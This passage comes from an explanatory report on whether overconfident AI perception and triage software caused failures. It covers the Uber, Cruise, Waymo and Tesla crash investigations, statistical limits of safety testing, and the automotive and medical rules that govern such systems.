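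The planner acted on the predictions, so the case meets the third part of the test. Whether a calibrated score would have changed the action depends on its timing. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase braking by at most 5 m/s² each second. Within those limits, the car needed about 41 metres to stop, so it had to start braking slightly more than two seconds before impact. At that point, the software still predicted that the "bicycle" would continue along the next lane. If it had assigned a substantial probability to a crossing, and the planner had taken that probability into account, the car could have slowed in time.

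### The one-second delay

The software correctly predicted a collision from 1.2 seconds before impact, so the car's behavior after that point was not due to a perception error. ATG had programmed the software to withhold braking for one second in any emergency that required braking beyond its limits. During that second, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path, and the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Hard braking could not, so the car only began to slow gradually and hit the woman at 63 km/h.

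Without this rule, the car could have started braking when the software recognised the emergency, with about 22 metres remaining. As a rough estimate, braking then within the software's limits would have reduced the impact speed to around 50 to 55 km/h. ATG later let the braking build up four times as fast, which would have reduced the speed to about 35 km/h. Both figures ignore any lag in the brakes. A better confidence score would have made no difference at this stage, because the rule would have prevented braking even if the software had been certain of a collision.

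ATG told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms could trigger needless extreme manoeuvres. Its engineers did not trust the software's emergency signal and relied on the operator instead. This failed because she was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show, from six seconds before impact until about one second before. NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. It named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with ATG's poor risk assessment and oversight among the contributing factors.

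The operator may have been overconfident in the car, though nobody measured her confidence. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode, and the NTSB cites research showing that people become worse at noticing a system's failures when those failures are rare. About five months before the crash, ATG had cut the number of operators per car from two to one, and its supervisors rarely reviewed the videos of operators at work.

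The car also had automatic emergency braking fitted by Volvo, its manufacturer, but ATG had switched it off because its radar could interfere with ATG's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three, though the simulation assumed ideal sensors. After the crash, ATG turned Volvo's system back on and removed the one-second delay from its own software. It also changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed and to allow for people crossing anywhere. In ATG's simulation, the revised software prevented the crash by braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This suggests that the changes in perception and prediction were responsible, since the delay applied only to emergencies.

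### Cruise: the wrong kind of collision

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, ran over her with its left front wheel and stopped. It set off again 0.05 seconds later and dragged her about six metres. Cruise hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the causes and released Exponent's analysis with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024).

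After a collision, the car's software estimated where on the vehicle the impact had occurred and how severe it was, then chose between stopping on the spot and pulling over. It located the impact from the object's tracked position just before the collision. The woman was lying so low that the lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her beside the car, recorded a side impact and chose to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software looked for a place further on.

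Unstable labels, a major factor in the Tempe crash, did not affect the decision to pull over. According to Exponent, when the software selected a response, it treated everything except vehicles and other large objects as a possible person. Even if it had classified the woman as a person with complete confidence, it would have pulled over as long as it located her beside the car.

The decision to pull over implies great confidence that nobody was under the car. Suppose that driving off with a person underneath is 10,000 times as bad as briefly blocking a lane. Under the threshold formula, the car should then stay still whenever the probability that someone is underneath exceeds about 0.01%. The legible parts of the analysis give no probability for the side impact, and it is unclear whether the software calculated one. The software may have been overconfident, or it may have had a reasonable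 estimate but acted only on the most likely impact location, as a triage program does when it picks the level with the highest score. In either case, a calibrated probability and a suitable decision rule would probably have kept the car still.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) lists further signs that the car failed to use. The car had tracked the woman until after the Nissan hit her, and one of its cameras showed her legs throughout the dragging. Koopman argues that, given this history, the car should have needed clearance from remote staff before it moved. The staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over by then.

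A simpler monitor limited the harm. When one wheel slipped against the woman's body, the monitor detected the mismatch in wheel speeds and put the car into a degraded mode that brought it to a halt. Otherwise, the car might have dragged her up to 30 metres. The monitor used wheel rotation, so the mistaken estimate of the woman's position did not affect it.

There is less evidence of overconfidence in the first collision. While the woman was crossing in front of it, the car more than doubled its speed because it predicted that she would be out of its lane in time. Koopman points out that California law requires drivers to slow down in this situation, but the prediction was right. The paths the car then predicted for the woman and the Nissan were consistent with the two colliding. The software checked only whether either would get in the car's way, not whether one might knock the other into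 its lane. This was a lack of competence rather than overconfidence, because the software estimated no probability for this event.

Exponent's analysis is less convincing on whether the car could have avoided the pedestrian. It calculated that braking 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed in the lane, would have prevented contact. The car sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before impact. Exponent nevertheless concluded that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timeline, in which the Nissan hit her 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did, so the software would have had about 2.1 seconds to begin braking.

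NHTSA also examined how Cruise cars behaved around pedestrians, based on two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Four incidents are too few to give a failure rate, but Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates that a collision with a risk of serious injury could recur every 10 to 100 million miles because of the defect. That rate is per mile, whereas testing calibration would require knowing what share of the collisions that the software recorded as side impacts were really frontal. Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed still.

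### Waymo: a pole with a low damage score

On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in an alley in Phoenix, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) gives four conditions under which such a collision could happen:

- The pole stood within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface.
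- The perception system gave the pole a low "damage score".
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would have avoided.

Waymo does not define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how much harm hitting the object would do. In the formula for expected loss, p × C_miss, such a score affects C_miss, the loss from a miss, while a confidence score gives the probability, p. A car that is 99% or even 100% certain that an object is ahead may still drive into it if the software rates the object as no more harmful than a plastic bag.

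Overconfidence could still have played a part at an earlier step. For example, if the software gave the pole a low score because it was almost certain that the pole was a bush, an inflated probability contributed to the error. Waymo did not explain in its filing how the software calculated the score, and it gave neither the score itself nor any threshold. The public record therefore supports only the conclusion that the software misjudged the harm and that the map had a gap. Waymo updated the software and the maps for all 672 affected vehicles, and The Robot Report confirms that the update corrected the damage score.

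### Tesla: software that may not detect its own blindness

NHTSA's investigation of FSD, Tesla's driver-assistance system, in poor visibility bears more directly on overconfidence. The alleged defect is in FSD's check for poor camera visibility. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this check either missed the problem or alerted the driver only just before impact. The check is in effect a second classifier, which assesses whether the one interpreting the camera images is reliable. If it wrongly classifies visibility as adequate, the driver gets no warning to take over.

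The investigation opened in October 2024 and at first covered about 2.4 million vehicles, according to NHTSA. In March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that typically precedes a recall. The file lists nine crashes, one of them fatal, and Just Auto reports that the agency is examining six more for a possible link. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla a request for further information, in which it still called the defect "alleged".

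The lack of a warning implies confidence that the car can see well enough. The nine crashes can't show how often that confidence is misplaced, because NHTSA selected only drives that ended in a collision. Investigators would also need to know how often FSD drove through similar fog or glare without a warning and detected everything it needed to. NHTSA has asked for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model. Those figures could give a crash rate for FSD as a whole, but not for poor visibility unless Tesla also broke them down by conditions.

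Some of NHTSA's other questions could help distinguish a failure to recognise poor visibility from a bad rule for alerting the driver. The agency asks which visibility problems the system cannot recognise, and how long it takes to alert the driver after recognising one. For each crash, it also asks about alerts that were "non-driver facing". If the logs contain such alerts, the software registered the poor visibility and the fault is in the rule for alerting the driver. If they contain none, the software may have failed to detect the problem, which would be better evidence of overconfidence.

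NHTSA has also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. Little can be inferred about its contents from the title. If Tesla's engineers counted how often radar detected vehicles that the cameras missed, those counts could provide the observed frequency that the four-part test requires.

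Even a well-calibrated warning might not have prevented every crash, because the driver would have had to receive it in time to react, and then respond. NHTSA has therefore asked how much time passed between the last visibility alert and each crash.

### Recalls that point to other faults

Several newer cases show why a dangerous action does not by itself establish overconfidence. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. The cars had evidently detected a reason to stop, so the most likely fault is in the rule for when to start moving again. Waymo's account of the defect mentions features meant to avoid holding up priority vehicles, so two rules may have conflicted. However, the cars would have behaved the same way if they had failed to keep track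 of the lights.

Regulators are now asking whether that recall worked. If cars with the new software still pass stopped buses illegally, the remedy was incomplete, but this alone would not show that the software is overconfident. It would be most useful to compare illegal passes per encounter with a stopped bus before and after the update, because the total could rise simply because a growing fleet meets more buses.

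Another Waymo defect appears to be mostly that the cars responded too weakly to a hazard they had detected. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), its cars might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded and potentially impassable lane on a higher-speed road. Either the software underestimated the probability that the water was too deep, or its threshold for stopping was too high.

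Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) allows more than one explanation for why its cars could enter freeway construction zones at speed. The cars may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. The first would be a fault in the decision rule. The cars could have failed to recognise the zone because they lacked the ability to do so or because a detector was too confident that the road was normal.

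Avride, another robotaxi developer, came under investigation over 16 crashes and later issued a recall. A cluster of crashes is reason to suspect that the software doesn't drive competently, especially if they happened in ordinary traffic. The crash count does not show whether the software failed to detect the other vehicles, mispredicted their movements or took too much risk. Investigators could identify which of these happened by comparing the recorded detections and predictions with the path the car took.

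### Crash rates across a fleet

Automated cars that sometimes make alarming errors may still crash less often than human drivers. In 2025, Waymo researchers led by Kristofer Kusano reported on the 56.7 million miles that the company's cars had driven up to January of that year with no one at the wheel. The cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any injury, a serious injury or an airbag deployment than a benchmark for human drivers in the same areas. Injury-causing collisions with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less common (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

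This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars were safer than the average driver on the roads they used, though the researchers worked for Waymo, which also supplied the mileage data. It does not automatically apply to other companies, to later software, or to new conditions such as the freeway construction zones in the 2026 recall. FSD is especially hard to compare with human drivers because a person supervises it and prevents some of the crashes the software would have caused.

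Even 56.7 million miles is a short distance for measuring the rarest harms. Road crashes in the United States kill about 1.3 people per 100 million miles, so about 0.7 deaths would be expected if humans drove the 56.7 million miles. A defect as rare as Cruise estimated its own to be would occur between 0.6 and 6 times. Such a small number of cases would barely change a fleet's overall injury rate, however severe they were.

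Between September 2016 and the Tempe crash, ATG's cars were in 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car, and none was a collision with a pedestrian. Despite this reassuring record, the software had no proper way to anticipate someone crossing in the middle of a block. Fleet-wide crash figures can hide such a dangerous gap, much as a low calibration error can hide a few very confident mistakes.

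### How much one crash can establish

A good crash report can establish that a failure is possible and trace the steps that led to it. It can also help with the fourth part of the test, because engineers can replay the recorded scene with one part of the system changed. Volvo and ATG ran replays for this purpose. Companies usually run these simulations themselves. They often change several things at once, so a replay that avoids the crash may not show which change was necessary.

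A crash report cannot show that a vehicle's software is poorly calibrated, because even perfectly calibrated software is sometimes wrong. If such software judges a million stretches of road to be clear with 99.999% confidence, it should be wrong about ten of them. Crash reports don't cover the other 999,990 judgments, which are needed to measure calibration.

Investigators also depend on what companies disclose. Exponent relied on data from Cruise and could not guarantee that it was complete. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to review its dealings with regulators, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed government officials the day after the crash. Cruise's staff played or tried to play a video of the crash in those meetings but did not point out the dragging. Connection problems probably kept some officials from seeing the video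 clearly. Electrek reports that NHTSA suspects crashes may be missing from Tesla's count.

Finding comparable scenes in a fleet's records takes time. After the San Francisco crash, Cruise spent about three weeks searching past driving data and running simulations to find out how often the failure could recur. The highest rate in its published estimate was still ten times the lowest.

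## How such failures are assessed before and during deployment

Before a system hurts anyone, safety assessors have to estimate how often it will fail. They usually name a hazard, trace it to a cause, set a limit on how often it may occur, test for it, restrict the system to the conditions in which it passed, and monitor it after release. These steps can expose overconfidence if someone measures how often the system's all-clear is wrong, but the main rules for cars and triage software rarely require that measurement.

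### From the hazard to the confidence behind it

A hazard statement describes a dangerous action in a particular situation. For example, an adult with asthma reports that a rescue inhaler is losing its effect, and a triage program advises seeing a doctor within 48 hours. In another example, a car is travelling at 100 km/h in fog, and its software fails to report a stopped vehicle ahead and holds the car's speed.

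Car engineers use ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), for hazards that can arise even when every part works as built. It covers unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies" in the specification or in performance. Uber's software had an incomplete specification because it made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. A detector that misses cars in fog has a performance problem. The 2022 edition is still current, but a revision with the same title (ISO, 2026) had reached the working-draft stage by July 2026. Makers of medical devices use a general risk-management standard, ISO 14971, which covers normal use as well as faults.

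The assessor then works out which confidence would have to be wrong for the hazard to occur. The triage program might underestimate the asthma patient's risk, estimate it correctly but choose the most likely urgency level, or have no record of the inhaler because the patient didn't mention it. Each cause needs its own test. Comparing displayed risks with outcomes would reveal an underestimate, and giving the decision rule a known risk would reveal whether it just picks the most likely level. To test for the missing information, testers can delete the inhaler from the patient's history and see whether the program asks about it.

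In the foggy lane, the detector may draw no box, the tracker may treat repeated misses as independent, and the visibility check may rate the view as adequate. The assessor therefore has to test the system's probabilities that the lane is empty and that the camera can see, because calibrating the scores on the detector's boxes tests neither.

### Choosing a tolerable rate

A decision threshold for individual patients is a poor way to limit a hazard such as missed emergencies. Suppose 5% of the people who consult the program about wheezing need the emergency department, and the hospital accepts a 2% risk for a patient sent home. The program could send home everyone who did not need emergency care and 38% of those who did, and the average risk among those sent home would still be just under 2%. A limit on missed emergencies is stricter. For example, the hospital might allow the program to tell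 at most 1% of the patients who need emergency care to wait.

The earlier driving example required a road-clear signal to be right 99.999% of the time. If one stretch of road in 1,000 is blocked, the car can meet that target by giving a false road-clear signal on at most about 1% of blocked stretches. If one foggy stretch in 100 is blocked, the limit falls to about 0.1%.

These numbers are hypothetical, and regulators have not set a figure for either hazard. The UN's new rules for automated driving require a system to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. To turn that standard into a miss rate for fog, regulators would need to know how often careful drivers overlook a stopped vehicle, but those misses also go unrecorded when the driver happens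 to change lanes.

### How many cases a test needs

If a system fails with probability p in each case, and the cases are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p for which this probability is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a failure rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 independent cases with no failures. The table shows how the required number of cases grows if some of them fail.

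| Rate to rule out | Cases needed with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 474 | 630 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,400 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 | 630,000 |

A good system can easily fail a test of the minimum size. If the limit is 1 failure in 100 cases and the system's true rate is 1 in 1,000, it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 300 cases. Testers also have to set the number of cases in advance, because the 95% confidence level no longer holds if they keep adding cases until the result looks good enough.

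Error rates are much harder to bound for rare groups. A test on 300,000 stretches of ordinary road might include only 300 in dense fog. If the car makes no errors, the upper bound on its error rate is 1 in 100,000 for the whole test but only 1 in 100 for fog. A hospital test with 10,000 patients might include 20 with asthma attacks that need emergency care. Even if the program refers all 20, its true miss rate for such patients could be as high as 14%.

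Dependent cases make a test look larger than it is. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 300,000 frames in under three hours. If the car meets 50 vehicles in that time, the test is closer to 50 independent cases, and the bound is about 6%. A common approximation of the number of independent cases divides the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of related cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. If the correlation between the 16 variants of each ChatGPT Health case were 0.8, the study's 960 responses would carry about as much information as 74 independent ones.

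Software updates can make old evidence obsolete. A fleet that encounters 25,000 stopped vehicles a month needs a year to collect 300,000 cases. If the company releases new software every month and can't show that the response to stopped vehicles is unchanged, it never has more than 25,000 cases for the current version, and the bound stays at about 1 in 8,300. Engineers can replay stored cases after each update to catch old errors that have returned. But once they have tuned the software on those cases, passing them is only weak evidence that it will handle new cases correctly.

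### Targeted tests and simulation

Testers can avoid most of this work by testing only on blocked stretches of road. If one stretch in 1,000 is blocked, 300 independent blocked stretches without a miss support the same limit as 300,000 ordinary ones. This method depends on knowing how often the road is blocked. If the true share is one in 200, the same 300 successes support a weaker limit of one false road-clear signal in 20,000 stretches, rather than one in 100,000. The vehicles used as obstacles must also be as hard to see as those on real roads.

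To test for the asthma hazard, a hospital could collect the records of 300 patients who turned out to need emergency care and check that the program refers them all. A program that refers everyone would pass, so the hospital also needs a test on ordinary patients. This second test can also show whether the program's risk estimates are calibrated.

Testers also have to decide which missed objects matter. *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2023) weights each object by its distance from the car, how close it will come and how soon. In a comparison of nine detectors on the driving dataset nuScenes, the detector that ranked best by the usual measure was not the best under these weights in several settings. The method does not count correct reports of empty space, because an image contains infinitely many places where no box belongs.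 A test of the road-clear signal therefore needs a countable unit, such as 100 metres of lane.

A simulator could quickly generate 300,000 foggy encounters, but the resulting bound applies to the simulator. If the simulator renders fog badly, every run contains the same error, and adding more runs won't correct it. Engineers can check for this by recreating some of the scenes on a test track and comparing the distances at which the detector finds the vehicle in simulation and on the track. The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their virtual tests are credible, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A June 2026 proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would also require them to document the limitations of each set of simulation tools.

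### Restricting the system and watching it in use

If a system passes only under some conditions, its maker can restrict it to those, which engineers call its operational design domain. Suppose the detector reliably finds stopped vehicles in fog up to 60 metres away, and the car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs about 91 metres to stop from 100 km/h and 59 metres from 79 km/h, so its speed limit in fog should be somewhat below 79 km/h to leave a margin.

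Such a limit works only if the car can detect fog. The weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not detect it reliably, and NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's visibility check has a similar weakness. Such a check needs its own hazard statement, tolerable failure rate and test.

The triage program could refer everyone who reports asthma and breathlessness to a nurse, whatever their score. This rule protects the patient even if the score is badly overconfident, but nurses would take more calls. It fails if the patient doesn't mention asthma, so the program has to include a question about it.

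Some errors will appear only in use. Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman, in *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, a 2023 survey, review four ways to detect perception errors while the car is driving:

- Monitor the network's confidence, which may itself be unrealistic unless engineers correct it first.
- Estimate whether accuracy has dropped, since nobody has labelled the images the car is seeing.
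- Look for contradictions between sensors or algorithms.
- Compare the scene with the system's past performance in similar conditions.

The third is probably the most useful against a false signal that the road is clear, because radar may detect a vehicle that the camera misses. It depends on enough of the sources being right and fails if they all miss the vehicle. After an alert, the system can return control to a driver or carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre, such as pulling over.

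Monitoring after release should also cover decisions that seemed to go well. An ISO standard includes a clause on what to observe during operation and how to resolve problems. A carmaker could record every case in which the system reported a clear road and a driver or another sensor contradicted it within a few seconds. A hospital could telephone a random sample of the patients whom the program told to wait. If it reaches 3,000 patients and none of them needed emergency care, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate of such cases is about 1 in 1,000. But patients who died or are in another hospital may not answer, so the hospital would also have to search other records for them.

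### Standards and rules for automated driving

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this approach to AI components. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI from the hazards of the whole vehicle, then gather evidence that the data, design and tests meet them. For the foggy lane, one requirement might limit how often the detector misses the same vehicle for a full second.

To conform to UL 4600, whose third edition appeared in 2023, a company needs a safety case, meaning a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It also needs independent assessment and indicators that show whether the safety case's claims still hold on the road. If the company claims in its safety case that camera and radar fail independently, it might count how often both miss the same vehicle. Neither UL 4600 nor the two ISO documents set a maximum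 calibration error, and all three are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

The United States has no federal test of whether an automated car drives competently. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that the government designed its vehicle safety standards mainly around human drivers. NHTSA intends to define "behavioral competencies" with objective tests and to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The Office of Management and Budget's regulatory agenda scheduled a first call for comments for October 2026. The transport department also promises such standards in its September 2026 strategy, but the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) notes that the strategy creates no binding obligations.

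With pass-or-fail tests, manufacturers would know exactly what standard they have to meet. Such tests are good at exposing a complete lack of competence, like the Uber car's, but they often miss rare errors. If a car stops for a hidden vehicle in all ten runs on a test track, its failure rate could still be as high as 26%. Manufacturers could also tune their software to the published test.

According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), companies must report a crash within five days if it kills someone, sends someone to hospital, sets off an airbag or involves a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. This applies to both driverless cars and driver-assistance systems such as Tesla's FSD, if the system was in use within 30 seconds of the crash. For driverless cars, companies must also report crashes in which a vehicle is towed away, and report less serious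 crashes monthly.

These reports are of little use for measuring overconfidence. NHTSA declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra burden, so a false road-clear signal goes unreported if the driver reacts in time. Companies must keep details such as the damage, the car's movement before the crash and a narrative up to date, but these details don't include confidence scores. The agency describes the scheme as an early warning of defects, and it follows up serious reports by requesting far more data, as it did in the FSD investigation.

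In June 2026 the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted two parallel sets of rules for automated driving, one for countries that approve vehicles before sale and one for countries that don't, such as the United States. In session reports collected in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a Japanese delegate explained that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests. An approval authority or designated assessor reviews the safety case, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Vehicles also need a data recorder. If it stored the classifier's confidence scores as well as the vehicle's actions, it could preserve the evidence that many crash accounts lack.

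These rules do not bind carmakers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of draft Regulation 185, the version on vehicle approval, on 30 July 2026. It becomes law only if no more than a fifth of the treaty's members object within six months, so the earliest possible date is the end of January 2027, although UN News had expected the rules to take effect about a month after the vote. Once the regulation is law, the EU can bring it into its own approval system, either as a requirement or as an alternative to EU law (European Commission, 2025). The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. In the United States, the parallel version would first have to go through national rule-making, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

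CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that the new framework also excludes driver assistance. It would therefore cover the foggy-lane hazard in a driverless car but not in one that a person is supervising. An older UN regulation, No. 171, covers many assistance systems in countries that apply it.

### Rules for triage software and chatbots

Many triage programs estimate risk, so researchers can test their calibration directly. In an external validation, they run the finished program on patients from hospitals or years that its developers did not use, as the University of Michigan did with Epic's sepsis program. They draw a calibration plot, with predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical. A calibrated program's points lie on the diagonal, and points above it mark patients whose risk the program underestimates.

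A plot for triage should enlarge the range around the decision threshold. For the earlier program that doubled the log-odds, axes from 0 to 100% would make the harmless error in the 30% group stand out, but the harmful error in the 5% group would be hard to see because its point would sit close to the diagonal in the bottom corner. Measuring a rate of 2% to within half a percentage point takes about 3,000 patients with scores near the threshold.

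TRIPOD+AI, a 27-item checklist that Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, lists what researchers should report when they develop or test prediction models. The items include how they measured performance, including calibration, and results for key subgroups. The checklist covers only how research papers are reported, so a paper can follow every item and still show very poor calibration, and it doesn't apply to a company that never publishes a study.

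In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some programs that advise health professionals, if the professional can review the basis for each recommendation and the software does not analyse medical images. The exemption might cover a tool that suggests an urgency level to a nurse, but not one that advises patients at home. Software that moves scans with suspected brain bleeds up the queue is also a regulated device. The FDA's rule for such software requires enough test cases from important subgroups to estimate performance in each, but does not mention calibration. The agency can also approve, in advance, a maker's plan for updating its medical AI and testing the updates.

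In the EU, software that supports decisions on diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device of at least moderate risk, so an outside body must assess it before sale. The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include those used for emergency patient triage. Providers must state the system's accuracy and how they measured it, and design it so that people can oversee it and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The Act does not require calibrated scores. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 to stand-alone triage systems and from August 2027 to AI in medical devices, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028, respectively.

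It is less clear whether these rules cover consumer chatbots. US and EU device law both depend on a product's intended purpose, and OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. That statement may not settle the matter, since regulators can also consider how a company promotes a product. Still, a triage app may need approval to tell the asthma patient to wait 48 hours, while a general chatbot could give the same advice without approval. OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT Health in the EU at launch.

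### Where the two sectors differ

The table compares the main duties. The medical column applies only to software that counts as a device.

| | Triage software | Automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Review before release | FDA or an outside body in the EU, depending on risk | No federal review of driving competence in the US; approval authority in the EU |
| Reporting deaths | Within 30 days in the US, 10 in the EU | Within 5 days in the US |
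| Reporting failures that harmed nobody | US: malfunctions likely to cause death or serious injury if they recur | US: not required without a crash |
| Calibration | No general requirement | No general requirement |

As written, the medical rules cover more events than the driving rules because they include some near misses, but in practice a missed emergency may not look like a malfunction. A company that has stated that its program finds 90% of emergencies can argue that a single missed emergency is within specification.

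Neither sector generally requires calibration, but each has a different reason to want it. A hospital that sets its own threshold needs accurate risk estimates, because if the scores are wrong, it can't predict the effect of changing the threshold. A carmaker controls both the score and the decision rule, so it could in principle prove the whole system safe without calibrating any part, much as the Swedish mammography trial showed that a screening procedure worked. Such a proof takes a great many cases. Calibrated probabilities for each component could reduce that number, but only if the company also has evidence of how the components' errors are related.

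The public seldom has a say in how harms are weighed to set a threshold. Hospitals can often adjust the alert level of a sepsis program, as the four health systems in the 2026 study did, so doctors and managers decide how many false alarms they will accept to catch one more case. For an autonomous car, the developer decides, and the pedestrians who bear the risk have no say. Regulators influence the choice only through phrases such as "unreasonable risk". A chatbot may have no explicit threshold, because its training determines how readily it sends people to hospital. If companies published the relative weight they gave to false alarms and missed cases, or the weight their product's behaviour implies, outsiders could at least debate it.

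### Can a safety case become paperwork?

Safety cases can also be overconfident. In 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the design flaws behind the fire, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that the Nimrod was already safe. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson argued more broadly in 2011 that people whose task is to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is and overlook the rest.

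Defenders of safety cases reply that a good one exposes assumptions that would otherwise stay hidden. If a company writes that its detector misses fewer than 1% of stopped vehicles in fog, a reviewer can ask how many independent encounters support the figure and which software version produced them. A general claim that the car has driven millions of miles gives the reviewer much less to check. Haddon-Cave himself wanted to keep safety cases, but recommended making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", so that the people writing them would look for dangers.

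This reply is convincing only if a competent reviewer can reject the safety case. The UN rules provide for such a reviewer. In the United States, the proposed SELF DRIVE Act would require a safety case for self-driving cars and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. But manufacturers could certify their own, as Smart Cities Dive reports. An association of independent truckers objects that nobody in government would have to verify the safety case before the vehicles reach the road, according to AlgeriaTech's *A Decade of Failed Attempts Ends With H.R.7390*. Under self-certification, regulators might not examine the company's claim about stopped vehicles in fog until a car had hit one. The bill passed a House subcommittee by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, according to the bill tracker Congress Docket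 (2026).
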